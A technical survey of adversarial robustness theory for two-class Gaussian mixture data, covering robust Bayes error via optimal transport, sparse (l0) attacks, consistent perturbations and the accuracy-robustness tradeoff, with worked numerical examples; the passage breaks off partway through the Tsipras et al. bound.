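# Limits of adversarial robustness for Gaussian mixture data: unavoidable error and the cost in samples

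## Gaussian classes, bounded perturbations and robust error

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it. The best-known cases are pairs of photographs that look the same to a person but get different labels from a neural network, though work on such attacks began with spam filters and malware detectors. The distribution of photographs has no known formula, so nobody can calculate how well the best possible classifier would resist these changes, or how many photographs a learner would need to find it. Theorists therefore often study data from two Gaussian (bell-shaped) clusters, one per class, for which they can calculate both. The usual version of this model comes from Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, who regard its simplicity as a strength in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018).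 If accurate classifiers are fragile even on two Gaussian clusters, it is unsurprising that neural networks are fragile too, and a hardness result for the simple problem also applies to any richer problem that can simulate it. The result implies nothing about a collection of photographs that doesn't contain the hard Gaussian problem.

### The model and the two kinds of error

An input x is a vector of d numbers. In the Gaussian model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and x is drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean yμ and covariance σ²I. Equivalently, x = yμ + σz, where z has d independent standard normal coordinates. The classes form two round clouds of equal width centred at μ and −μ, which overlap more as the noise level σ grows. With a general covariance matrix Σ in place of σ²I, the clouds can be stretched and tilted.

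Researchers still use the Gaussian mixture model. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) uses it to prove results about transformers, and *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) applies Gaussian mixtures to the internal representations of pretrained networks.

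The attacker, or adversary, sees x and y and may add a vector δ of size at most ε to the input. "Size" usually means an ℓp norm, (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p) for p ≥ 1. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an ℓ∞ attacker on an image may change every pixel by up to ε. The inputs within reach form a ball around x, which is round for ℓ2 and cube-shaped for ℓ∞. In d = 10,000 dimensions, a corner of the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε lies at ℓ2 distance 100ε from the centre, so radii in different norms are not directly comparable.

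The ℓ0 "norm" counts the coordinates that δ changes, and the attacker may give those coordinates any values. It isn't a true norm, since doubling δ doesn't change the count. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021) point out in *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* that its ball is also non-convex. The midpoint of two inputs that each differ from x in one coordinate can differ from x in two.

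The standard error of a classifier f is the probability that f(x) ≠ y. Its robust error is the probability that some x′ in the ball around x has f(x′) ≠ y. Because x belongs to its own ball, the robust error is at least as large as the standard error. A rule that always answers +1 has robust error exactly 1/2, so a classifier with robust error 1/2 does no better than one that ignores its input. The robust Bayes error is the lowest robust error that any classifier can reach, even with full knowledge of the distribution.

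A point counts toward the robust error if a harmful x′ exists, even if no one could find it in a reasonable time. An experiment that runs one particular attack can therefore underestimate the robust error but can't overestimate it.

### Three definitions of an adversarial example

Robust error compares the classifier's answer h(x′) at the altered input x′ with the true label c(x) of the original input x. Some authors compare h(x′) with something else, so their theorems concern a different quantity. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the literature into three definitions. Under the prediction-change definition, x′ is adversarial if h(x′) ≠ h(x), whether or not either answer is right. The error-region definition requires h(x′) ≠ c(x′), so the classifier must be wrong about the altered input itself. The corrupted-instance definition requires h(x′)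 ≠ c(x), on the view that the classifier's job is to recover the original input's label.

They can disagree even in one dimension. Let μ = 1, σ = 1 and ε = 0.3, and suppose for the moment that the true label is the sign of x. A classifier with its boundary at 0.5 is then wrong for x between 0 and 0.5.

At x = −0.1, the classifier correctly answers −1, and no shift of up to 0.3 moves the input past the classifier's threshold of 0.5, so the answer can't change. The prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions therefore don't count this input. The error-region definition does, because a shift to x′ = 0.1 reaches a point where the truth is +1 and the classifier still answers −1. At x = 0.1, the classifier is wrong even without a shift, so the error-region and corrupted-instance definitions count the input, but the prediction-change definition does not. The table gives the inputs that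 each definition counts, with their probability under the Gaussian model, for this classifier and for one that agrees with the truth everywhere.

| Definition | Boundary at 0.5 | Boundary at 0 (always correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change, h(x′) ≠ h(x) | 0.2 to 0.8 (14.4%) | −0.3 to 0.3 (14.5%) |
| Corrupted instance, h(x′) ≠ c(x) | 0 to 0.8 (19.2%) | −0.3 to 0.3 (14.5%) |
| Error region, h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | −0.3 to 0.8 (26.5%) | none (0%) |

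A classifier that is right everywhere has no adversarial examples under the error-region definition, however easily an attacker can flip its answers near zero.

The gap can be much wider than in this example. Diochnos and colleagues study rules that answer "yes" when every bit on a certain list is 1, applied to random strings of bits. If the true rule lists 5 bits and the learned rule lists 100, their formulas give an average of about 50 bit flips to change the learned rule's prediction, but at most 6 to reach an input that it mislabels. They prefer the error-region definition because it shows that the learned rule is very fragile, while counting the flips needed to change its prediction makes it look sturdy.

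The choice of definition matters less for images. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) observes that the definitions nearly coincide for images because classifiers are usually right on clean inputs and a tiny change rarely alters what a picture shows. The error-region definition is also hard to apply in practice because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) mentions, experimenters usually have no labels for perturbed inputs.

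In the Gaussian model, the natural reference is the original label y, which the coin produced and every example has. The same x can come from either cloud, so the true label isn't a function of x, and taking the sign of x as the truth was only a convention. Measured against y, the classifier with its boundary at 0 has a standard error of 15.9% and a robust error of 24.2%. Robust error in the Gaussian model is thus the corrupted-instance definition with y in place of c(x).

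### The robust error of a linear classifier

A linear classifier with weight vector w predicts the sign of w·x. It classifies x correctly when y(w·x) is positive, and the attacker wants to lower that score to zero or below. The most a perturbation δ of size ε can lower the score is the maximum of w·δ over all allowed δ, which equals ε‖w‖∗, where ‖·‖∗ is the dual of the norm that limits δ.

The ℓ∞ case shows where the dual norm comes from. The attacker moves every coordinate by the full ε in whichever direction reduces the margin, and coordinate i contributes a reduction of ε|wᵢ|. These add up to ε‖w‖₁. An ℓ2 attacker does best by moving along w or against it, which reduces the margin by ε‖w‖₂. In general, the dual of ℓp is ℓq with 1/p + 1/q = 1. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, use the same step for a broad family of convex,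 symmetric perturbation sets.

So the classifier survives every allowed perturbation of x exactly when y(w·x) > ε‖w‖∗. The rest is one-dimensional. Since yx is μ plus Gaussian noise, the score y(w·x) is itself Gaussian, with mean w·μ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. The robust error is the probability that this score comes out at or below ε‖w‖∗:

robust error of w = Q((w·μ − ε‖w‖∗) / (σ‖w‖₂))

Here Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t, so Q(0) = 1/2, Q(1) ≈ 0.159 and Q(3) ≈ 0.0013. Setting ε = 0 gives the standard error. For a general covariance Σ, √(wᵀΣw) replaces σ‖w‖₂. In the one-dimensional example with the boundary at 0, the formula gives Q(1 − 0.3) = Q(0.7) ≈ 24.2%, as above.

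Only the term ε‖w‖∗ depends on the attacker's norm. *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification* (2019) extends its analysis from ℓ2 to general ℓp attacks by changing the norm in this term. Multiplying w by a positive constant does not change the robust error, which depends instead on how w distributes its weight over the coordinates.

The formula has no ℓ0 version, because one coordinate with unlimited range can lower the score without limit. If a linear classifier has any non-zero weight, an attacker who may change one coordinate can set the matching coordinate to a huge value of the wrong sign and force a wrong answer on every input, so the robust error is 1. Delgosha and colleagues put this error at 1/2 for every linear classifier, but that is correct only for one that gives every input the same answer. They propose a non-linear rule that first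 drops coordinates that do more harm than good. For an attacker with a budget of k coordinates, it then discards the k largest and k smallest of the remaining products wᵢxᵢ and adds up the rest.

### Learning from samples

A learner doesn't know μ and has to use n labelled examples to choose a classifier. Sample complexity is the number of examples it needs to reach a stated error with a stated probability. For example, *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) requires robust error of at most η on each class with probability at least 2/3. The 2/3 is arbitrary, because multiplying n by a factor that grows with log(1/δ) is enough to cut the chance of failure to any smaller value δ.

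Adversarial training is the usual method for finding a robust classifier. Ordinary training picks the parameters θ that make a loss small on the training inputs as they stand, whereas adversarial training minimises the loss at the worst allowed perturbation of each one:

minimise over θ the average of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ; x + δ, y)

Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a neural network, so Schmidt and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent. This method repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and moves the point back into the ball whenever it leaves. The outer minimisation then updates the parameters to reduce the loss on these perturbed inputs. Kumano counts adversarial training among the most reliable defences, though the extra steps require substantially more computation than standard training.

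For a linear classifier, the inner maximisation over perturbations can be solved exactly. If the loss decreases as the score y(w·x) increases, the worst perturbation lowers the score to y(w·x) − ε‖w‖∗. Training still minimises a smooth surrogate for the robust error, averaged over n examples rather than the whole distribution. Both the surrogate and the finite sample can lead to a different w from the one that minimises the robust error.

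### A running example with 10,000 coordinates

Suppose d = 10,000, σ = 5, and every coordinate of μ equals 1. A single coordinate is then nearly useless for predicting the label. Its mean is ±1 and its noise has standard deviation 5, so guessing the label from its sign fails with probability Q(0.2), about 42%.

Among linear classifiers that use all the coordinates, the one with w along μ has the smallest standard error. No non-linear rule does better, because μ·x contains all the information x has about the label. The standard Bayes error is therefore Q(‖μ‖₂/σ). Here ‖μ‖₂ = √10,000 = 100 and σ = 5, so the error is Q(20), or about 2.8 × 10⁻⁸⁹, and the best classifier practically never errs on clean data.

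Now suppose an ℓ∞ attacker can shift every coordinate by up to ε = 0.5. With w = μ, w·μ and ‖w‖₁ are both 10,000 and ‖w‖₂ is 100. The robust error is therefore Q((10,000 − 5,000)/500) = Q(10), which is still only about 8 × 10⁻²⁴.

Another classifier has weight 6 on half of the coordinates and −4 on the other half. Its w·μ is again 10,000, and ‖w‖₂ is about 510. On clean data it errs with probability Q(3.92), or about one input in 23,000. But its ℓ1 norm is 50,000, so at ε = 0.2 the attacker can lower the score by 10,000, which is all of the average signal, and the robust error is exactly 1/2. At ε = 0.5 the argument of Q is about −5.9, and nearly every input has a perturbation that fools the classifier. The weights of −4 cancel much of the signal from the weights of 6, but the attacker's effect on the score depends on the absolute values of the weights, so the negative weights add to it.

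An ℓ2 attacker with the same nominal radius of 0.5 has little effect on this classifier. The attack lowers the score by at most 255, and the robust error is Q(3.82), still below one in 10,000.

### What "impossible" can mean

Bubeck and colleagues listed four possible reasons why all known classifiers were vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has yet found the right algorithm. The last two both concern the method of learning, so it is convenient to group them. A theorem that robust classification is impossible may then be about whether a robust classifier exists, how much data is needed to find one, or the method of learning.

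The best robust error for a known distribution does not depend on the amount of data or computing time. Kumano, who works with ℓ2 attacks, assumes that the radius is smaller than ‖μ‖₂, since otherwise the attacker could cancel the mean. In the running example, an ℓ2 attacker needs a radius of 100 to do that, while an ℓ∞ attacker needs only 1. Beyond these radii, the attacker can make the two classes coincide, and more data or a better network would not help.

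A learner also needs enough samples to approach that error. Even if a good classifier exists, a learner with unlimited computing power may have too few examples to tell it apart from bad ones. Schmidt and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of samples needed, which holds for every learning algorithm, however long it runs. More data or prior knowledge about μ can overcome this limit.

Can a feasible algorithm, or the usual training method, find such a classifier? Even with enough samples, the search may take exponential time. A fast algorithm may also succeed where adversarial training settles on weights like the 6 and −4 above. A bad answer to any one of these questions could explain why a network stays fragile after adversarial training, so the network's measured accuracy can't by itself show whether the limit lies in the data or in the method.

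## The lowest robust error any classifier can reach

To tell whether a limit comes from the data or from the training method, one has to know how well the best possible classifier would do. Bhagoji and colleagues calculate this without searching through classifiers. They use the fact that an attacker can sometimes move an input of class +1 and an input of class −1 to the same point. Any classifier gives that point a single label, so it gets at least one of the two inputs wrong. The lowest robust error therefore depends on how many such pairs one can form.

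### Pairing inputs that an attacker can make identical

Suppose the inputs are numbers and ε = 1. Class −1 consists of 0, 1 and 5, class +1 consists of 2, 6.5 and 9, and all six are equally likely. The attacker can make two inputs identical if they are at most 2 apart, which gives three conflicts between the classes: 0 with 2, 1 with 2, and 5 with 6.5. The last two conflicts have no input in common, so every classifier gets at least two of the six inputs wrong under attack. A rule that answers +1 above 7 and −1 otherwise gets exactly two wrong (2 and 6.5), so the lowest robust error is 1/3. Two errors are enough for three conflicts because the input 2 is part of two of them. For finite sets like this one, the König–Egerváry theorem of graph theory guarantees that the largest number of conflicts with no input in common equals the smallest number of inputs that a classifier must get wrong.

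For continuous distributions, a coupling takes the place of the list of pairs. A coupling of the two classes is a joint distribution over pairs (x, x′) in which x on its own follows the distribution of class +1 and x′ on its own follows that of class −1. In effect, it matches every bit of probability in one class with an equal bit in the other. Now charge 1 for each pair whose perturbation sets do not meet and 0 for each pair whose sets do. For a norm-bounded attacker, the charge is 1 when ‖x − x′‖ > 2ε. The optimal transport cost C is the smallest average charge that any coupling achieves, and the theorem of Bhagoji and colleagues is

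lowest robust error = (1 − C)/2

In the six-number example, one pair in three has a charge of 1 under the best coupling, so C = 1/3 and the formula again gives 1/3.

Half of the proof shows that any coupling gives a lower bound on every classifier's robust error. A classifier gets at most one input right in a pair with charge 0 and at most two in a pair with charge 1, or at most 1 + charge in either case. Averaging over the coupling shows that its robust accuracy on class +1 plus its robust accuracy on class −1 is at most 1 plus the average charge. Since the classes are equally likely, its robust error is at least (1 − average charge)/2.

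It is harder to show that some classifier attains the best of these bounds. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, give a short argument based on Strassen's theorem. By that theorem, C is also the largest value, over closed sets A, of the probability that a +1 input lies in A minus the probability that a −1 input lies within 2ε of A. Given a set A that achieves this maximum, the classifier answers +1 at exactly the points within ε of A. The attacker can't cause an error on a +1 input in A, and can cause one on a −1 input only if it lies within 2ε of A. Adding the two kinds of error gives (1 − C)/2.

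When ε = 0, C is the total variation distance between the classes, and the formula gives the ordinary Bayes error. The theorem holds under almost no assumptions about the two distributions, so researchers have also computed its bound on image datasets, which a later section covers.

### The Gaussian case, step by step

An attacker in the Gaussian model can ignore the classifier and choose one vector z with ‖z‖ ≤ ε, then subtract it from every input labelled +1 and add it to every input labelled −1. This moves the two classes towards each other without changing their shape, and their means become μ − z and −(μ − z). Classifying the shifted data is an ordinary problem with no attacker, so any classifier's error is at least Q of the noise-scaled length of μ − z. The noise-scaled length of a vector v is √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), which equals ‖v‖₂/σ when the covariance is σ²I.

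Let z* be the allowed shift that minimizes this length, and let α be the minimum. Every classifier then has robust error of at least Q(α), since an attacker who can adapt to each input is at least as strong as one who uses a fixed shift. In terms of couplings, wherever the moved clouds overlap, the shift pairs each +1 input with the −1 input that lands on the same point.

The linear classifier with w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z*) does this well. By the formula for linear classifiers, its robust error is Q((w·μ − ε‖w‖∗)/√(wᵀΣw)), where ε‖w‖∗ is the largest value of w·z over all allowed z. That largest value is w·z*. If some other allowed z had a larger w·z, the attacker could move from z* a little way towards it, since the set of allowed perturbations is convex. This would shorten μ − z* further, so z* would not have been the best shift. The numerator is therefore w·(μ − z*) = α², and the denominator is α,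 so the robust error is exactly Q(α).

The lower bound applies to every classifier, including neural networks, and a linear classifier attains it, so the robust Bayes error of the Gaussian model is Q(α). If the attacker can reduce α to 0, the bound is 1/2, and a classifier that always predicts the same class attains it. The proof works for every ℓp norm with p ≥ 1 and any covariance, provided both classes share it. Pydi and Jog treat some pairs of class distributions outside this model, but only in one dimension.

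With covariance σ²I, the optimisation has explicit solutions, which hold for ε up to ‖μ‖ in the attacker's norm:

- ℓ2 attacker: α = (‖μ‖₂ − ε)/σ
- ℓ∞ attacker: α = ‖(|μ| − ε)₊‖₂/σ

The notation (|μ| − ε)₊ means that each coordinate's mean shrinks towards zero by ε and stops at zero. An ℓ2 attacker moves the classes straight towards each other along μ. An ℓ∞ attacker shrinks each coordinate's mean separately, which removes the difference between the classes in any coordinate whose mean is within ε of zero. As ε grows, the best classifier changes to give more weight to the remaining coordinates. The next section covers the resulting conflict with ordinary accuracy.

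Suppose the running example keeps d = 10,000 and σ = 5, but 100 coordinates have mean 3 and the other 9,900 have mean 0.3. Without an attack, α is about 8.5, and the weak coordinates contribute roughly half of α². An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 0.3 makes the weak coordinates useless and reduces α to 5.4. Increasing ε further affects only the 100 strong coordinates, so α falls more slowly, to 4 at ε = 1 and 2 at ε = 2. The lowest robust error at ε = 2 is still only 2.3%, even though 99% of the coordinates have been useless since ε = 0.3.

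Unequal noise also changes the best attack. Let μ = (1, 1), with a noise standard deviation of 1 in the first coordinate and 0.1 in the second. The second coordinate carries nearly all the information, and the standard Bayes error is far below one in a billion. If an ℓ2 attacker with ε = 1 shifts the two classes toward each other along μ, the lowest possible error rises to only 0.16%. The best shift is about (0.24, 0.97), almost entirely in the low-noise coordinate, and raises it to 20.8%. As Bhagoji and colleagues explain, the attacker can exploit any mismatch between the shape of the noise and the shape of the perturbation set.

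### Where robust accuracy falls to chance

The value of α is 0 exactly when μ is an allowed shift, that is, when ε is at least ‖μ‖ in the attacker's norm. At this radius and above, the best classifier's robust accuracy is at chance. The threshold doesn't depend on the noise level σ.

In the running example, every coordinate has the same mean, so the best shift is a multiple of μ whatever the norm, and α = 20(1 − ε/‖μ‖). The thresholds are ‖μ‖∞ = 1 for an ℓ∞ attacker and ‖μ‖₂ = 100 for an ℓ2 attacker. (An ℓ1 attacker, who has a budget for the sum of all the changes, would need 10,000.)

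| ℓ∞ radius | ℓ2 radius | α | Robust Bayes error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸⁹ |
| 0.5 | 50 | 10 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| 0.8 | 80 | 4 | 0.003% |
| 0.9 | 90 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 0.95 | 95 | 1 | 15.9% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.2 | 42.1% |
| 1 or more | 100 or more | 0 | 50% |

An attacker with 80% of the threshold radius causes almost no unavoidable error, and nearly all of the increase occurs over the last fifth of the radius. The increase is this steep because the initial separation is large, at 20 standard deviations. With σ = 50 instead of 5, the threshold would still be 1, but α would start at 2. The standard Bayes error would then be 2.3%, and an ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 0.5 would force an error of 15.9%.

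The best classifier's robust error never exceeds chance level, but other classifiers can do worse than chance. At an ℓ∞ radius of 1.1, the classifier with weights along μ has a robust error of Q(−2), or 97.7%, which is much worse than the error of a rule that ignores its input.

The perturbation that prevents any classifier from recovering the label is also small compared with the natural variation in the data. It moves each coordinate by 1, while the noise has a standard deviation of 5. Its ℓ2 length is 100, but two independent inputs from the same class typically lie about 700 apart. A person who compared the original with the altered input might well call the change minor. The attack succeeds because its 10,000 small changes add up along a direction that matters for the label, whereas random noise of the same size mostly cancels out along that direction.

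Pydi and Jog show that, for general distributions, the lowest robust error is 1/2, the level of chance, if and only if the ∞-Wasserstein distance between the classes is at most 2ε. This distance is the smallest δ for which some coupling pairs all of one class with all of the other so that no pair is more than δ apart. In the Gaussian model, one class is a copy of the other shifted by 2μ, so the distance is 2‖μ‖ and the chance threshold is again ε = ‖μ‖.

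Pydi and Jog also derive a lower bound from the more familiar p-Wasserstein distances, which average over pairs instead of taking the worst one. In the running example with an ℓ2 attacker, this bound is (1 − (100/ε)^p)/2. It is zero or negative for every radius up to 100, including 95, where the lowest robust error is actually 15.9%. They say these bounds are often too loose to be practical, so they compute the exact transport cost where they can.

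### Attackers who change only a few coordinates

The proof that a linear classifier is optimal depends on convexity, so it does not apply to ℓ0 attackers, who may rewrite any k coordinates. A fixed shift is also a weak attack here. With k = 1,700, it could reduce 1,700 of the 10,000 means in the running example to zero, but α would only drop from 20 to about 18.

An attacker who chooses different coordinates for different inputs does far better. Delgosha and colleagues construct such an attack for independent coordinates. Suppose an input is labelled +1 and one of its coordinates has a positive mean in that class. If the coordinate's value is negative, it already favors class −1, so the attacker leaves it unchanged. If the value is positive, the attacker keeps it with probability equal to its likelihood under class −1 divided by its likelihood under class +1, and otherwise replaces it with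 a random number that doesn't depend on the label. For inputs labelled −1, the attacker does the same with the signs and classes swapped. Afterwards, the coordinate has the same distribution in both classes, so it contains no information about the label.

When each coordinate is only weakly informative about the class, the attacker can leave most values unchanged. In the running example, the attacker changes each coordinate with a probability of about 16%, or 1,585 coordinates on average, with a standard deviation of 37. A budget of k = 1,700 is enough for more than 99.9% of inputs, so the lowest robust error at that budget is within 0.1 percentage points of 50%.

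Truncation, the step from the previous section that ignores the k largest and k smallest products wᵢxᵢ, protects a classifier against smaller budgets. All the coordinates in the running example are equally informative, so none need to be filtered out beforehand. Suppose k = 400 and the true label is +1. The attacker does best by replacing the 400 largest products with hugely negative ones. The rule discards these and the 400 largest that remain, then adds up the lowest 9,200 of the original products. With all weights equal to 1, this sum averages about 1,770 with a standard deviation of about 470, so the robust error is below one in 10,000. The average falls to zero at k of about 515, and the rule fails from that point on. These two calculations don't determine how well the best classifier can do when between roughly 500 and 1,600 coordinates are changed.

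Delgosha and colleagues prove a general version for large d. They scale the problem so that the noise-scaled length of μ is 1, so the standard Bayes error is Q(1), or 15.9%. If all coordinates are equally informative, the outcome changes when k is around √d, up to logarithmic factors. When k is well below √d, truncation neutralises the attack and the error stays near 15.9%. When k is well above √d, no classifier does better than guessing. In the running example, the budget is a larger share of the coordinates because each coordinate is 20 times as informative as it would be under their scaling with the same d.

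When some coordinates are more informative than others, a classifier can sometimes withstand a larger budget by ignoring the most informative one. In one example, the first coordinate has mean d^(−1/3) and all the others have means near d^(−1/2), with unit noise. For d = 1,000,000, the first is about ten times as informative as any other. A truncating classifier that uses it can withstand budgets up to nearly d^(1/3), or 100 coordinates, while one that ignores it can withstand budgets up to nearly d^(1/2), or 1,000. For some other choices of μ, the lowest robust error rises gradually with the budget instead of jumping suddenly.

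These theorems apply in the limit of large d, and convergence is slow. The upper bound on the error includes an extra term, 1/√(2 log d), which is still 0.23 at d = 10,000. The theorems therefore establish how the critical budget grows but give little information about the error at any realistic dimension. The matching upper and lower bounds also require independent noise across coordinates. A follow-up, *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022), again assumes independent noise and concludes that truncation combined with adversarial training comes close to the lowest robust error as d grows.

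Delgosha and colleagues also write that any piecewise-linear classifier, such as a standard ReLU network, fails completely against ℓ0 attacks. This can't be right as stated, because their own truncation rule is a counterexample. The rule sorts numbers and adds up the middle ones, which is a piecewise-linear operation, so a ReLU network could in principle compute it. This doesn't show that ordinary training would find such a network.

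### Erased evidence and fooled classifiers

At the threshold ε = ‖μ‖, an attacker can choose z = μ, which turns both classes into the same Gaussian centred at zero. The perturbed input is then statistically independent of the label, so even a human expert could only guess.

This differs from the usual picture of an adversarial example, in which the correct label is still obvious but the classifier gets it wrong. In the Gaussian model, the log-odds of label +1 given an input x, 2μ·x/σ², measure how obvious the label is. For a typical +1 input in the running example, they are about 800. After the worst ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.5, they are still about 400, so the evidence for the true label is overwhelming and an error is due to the classifier. At ε = 1, the log-odds average 0, with a standard deviation of 40. Someone unaware of the attack would usually be very confident about the label of such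 an input, but would be wrong half the time.

A detector could easily flag inputs altered by the attack at the threshold, because μ·x is almost never near zero on clean data. But it could not determine which class they came from, and declining to classify an input still counts toward robust error.

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026) separate the two situations in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*. They call a perturbation consistent if it changes the classifier's answer but leaves unchanged the input's true score, which determines the label probabilities. In their consistent robust error, the attacker can use only perturbations that preserve this score. They mostly study inputs drawn from a single Gaussian and labeled by a linear rule, but their condition for a consistent attack to exist holds for any input distribution. In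 the two-class Gaussian model with covariance σ²I, the true score is μ·x, so a consistent perturbation δ must satisfy μ·δ = 0.

This restriction weakens the attacker. Adding a multiple of μ to the weights w makes no difference to w·δ when μ·δ = 0, so the part of w that lies along μ is safe. The most the attacker can lower the score is ε times the smallest value of ‖w − νμ‖∗ over all numbers ν, instead of ε‖w‖∗. For an ℓ2 attacker, that smallest value is the length of the component of w at right angles to μ. The consistent robust error of a linear classifier is therefore

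Q((w·μ − ε min over ν of ‖w − νμ‖∗) / (σ‖w‖₂))

The two linear classifiers from the previous section are at opposite extremes. If w = μ, the minimum is 0 and consistent attacks have no effect at any radius. At an ℓ∞ radius of 1, this classifier has a robust error of 50% but a consistent robust error of 2.8 × 10⁻⁸⁹, the same as its standard error. All of the unavoidable error therefore comes from perturbations that alter the evidence.

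For the classifier with weights 6 and −4, the minimum over ν is 50,000, which equals ‖w‖₁, so requiring an ℓ∞ attack to be consistent doesn't weaken it. The worst attack on a +1 input lowers half of the coordinates by ε and raises the other half by ε, which leaves μ·x unchanged. At ε = 0.2, the robust error and the consistent robust error are both 50%, and this failure is due entirely to the classifier's weights.

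Vilucchio and colleagues acknowledge that this strict definition gives a conservative count. A perturbation that lowers the log-odds from 800 to 799 counts as inconsistent, although the right answer is as clear as before. The consistent robust error is therefore a lower bound on how often a classifier fails while the label is still recognisable, and the ordinary robust error is an upper bound. Vilucchio and colleagues suggest extending the definition to allow small changes in the score.

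A learner who knows μ can set w = μ and rule out consistent attacks, but a learner with limited examples will end up with weights that point slightly away from μ. Vilucchio and colleagues attribute part of this error in direction to the training algorithm, and better tuning can reduce that part. The rest persists even for the best possible estimator as long as the number of examples is a fixed multiple of d, unless the learner knows in advance that the true weights have a special form, such as being sparse.

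In high dimensions, even a modest misalignment can leave a classifier vulnerable to small perturbations. In one calculation, a classifier learns by ordinary training from d examples, where d is the number of coordinates, and the inputs have length about 1. An ℓ2 attacker who uses only consistent perturbations can flip half of its answers with a radius of about 1/√d, or 1% of the input's length when d = 10,000. With more examples, the consistent robust error falls faster than the ordinary robust error.

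## When robust and ordinary accuracy conflict

The most robust classifier in the Gaussian model has weights Σ⁻¹(μ − z*), where z* is the attacker's best fixed shift. Without an attacker, z* is zero, and the weights Σ⁻¹μ give the lowest standard error. If the two weight vectors point in the same direction, the same classifier minimizes both robust and standard error. Otherwise, no classifier minimizes both, even with full knowledge of the distribution.

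### Why the attacker's norm matters

Any shift of the classes has a length in the attacker's norm, which measures how much of the budget it uses, and a noise-scaled length, which measures how far it moves the classes relative to the noise. Bhagoji and colleagues show that the same classifier is best for every ε when the two lengths are proportional, as they are for an ℓ2 attacker and equal noise in every coordinate. The best shift then points along μ, so all the weights shrink by the same factor and no prediction changes.

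The best ℓ∞ shift usually changes the ratios between the classifier's weights. With ε = 0.1, it reduces a coordinate mean of 2 by 5% and a coordinate mean of 0.05 to zero, so the best robust classifier has to put relatively more weight on coordinates with large means.

An ℓ2 attacker causes the same problem if the noise is uneven. In the earlier example with μ = (1, 1) and noise standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, the weights that minimize error on clean data are in a ratio of 1 to 100. At ε = 1, their robust error is 46%, while the lowest possible is 20.8%. The classifier that reaches 20.8% has weights in a ratio of about 1 to 4. It misclassifies about two clean inputs in a million, while the other classifier misclassifies almost none.

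A mismatch doesn't always lead to a conflict. The running example has an ℓ∞ attacker and round noise, but every coordinate has the same mean, so the attacker shrinks all the means in proportion. In *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021) give the exact condition for an ℓ∞ attacker and equally likely classes. If the noise is independent across coordinates, the two classifiers coincide only when all the non-zero means have the same absolute value and that value is at least ε. They consider such symmetry unimaginable in real data.

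### One strong coordinate and 10,000 weak ones

Suppose σ = 1, the first coordinate has mean 2, and 10,000 others each have mean 0.05. Each weak coordinate alone predicts the label barely better than a coin flip, but together they carry more information than the strong one. The squared length of μ is 2² + 10,000 × 0.05² = 4 + 25 = 29, so the lowest standard classification error is Q(√29) = Q(5.39), or about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸.

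Now let an ℓ∞ attacker use ε = 0.1 against this classifier, whose weights are w = μ. The attacker can lower the score by ε‖w‖₁ = 0.1 × (2 + 500) = 50.2, while the average score is only 29. The robust error is therefore

Q((29 − 50.2)/5.39) = Q(−3.94) ≈ 99.996%

Almost all of this damage comes from the weak coordinates. The attacker changes their average contribution from 25 to −25, while the strong coordinate's contribution falls only from 4 to 3.8.

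A classifier that uses only the first coordinate has a standard error of Q(2), or 2.3%. The attacker can reduce the mean of that coordinate from 2 to 1.9, so the classifier's robust error is Q(1.9), or 2.9%. This is the robust Bayes error, the lowest robust error any classifier can achieve, because the attacker can reduce every weak mean to zero, which leaves α = 2 − 0.1 = 1.9 in the formula.

Requiring robustness at ε = 0.1 thus raises the standard error from about one in 28 million to one in 44. The table shows how the best classifier changes as ε increases to 0.1.

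| ε | Most robust weights (strong, weak) | Standard error of these weights | Robust error of these weights | Robust error of w = μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 0.05 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.02 | 1.98, 0.03 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.016% | 0.021% |
| 0.04 | 1.96, 0.01 | 0.0025% | 1.4% | 4.9% |
| 0.05 | 1.95, 0 | 2.3% | 2.6% | 23.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.9, 0 | 2.3% | 2.9% | 99.996% |

Most of the loss in ordinary accuracy occurs just before ε reaches 0.05, as the weights on the weak coordinates approach zero. Beyond 0.05, increasing ε does not reduce the robust classifier's ordinary accuracy further, but it quickly reduces the robust accuracy of the classifier with w = μ.

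### A bound for every accurate classifier

The best-known theorem about this conflict uses a similar construction. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) replaces the strong Gaussian coordinate with one that equals the label y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d − 1 coordinates are Gaussian with mean my and variance 1, where m is small. If m is at least 3/√(d − 1), the average of these coordinates has the same sign as y more than 99% of the time.

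An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 2m can shift every weak coordinate from mean my to mean −my. The weak coordinates then have exactly the distribution that they would have under the opposite label. The theorem states that any classifier with a standard error of at most η has

robust accuracy ≤ ηp/(1 − p)

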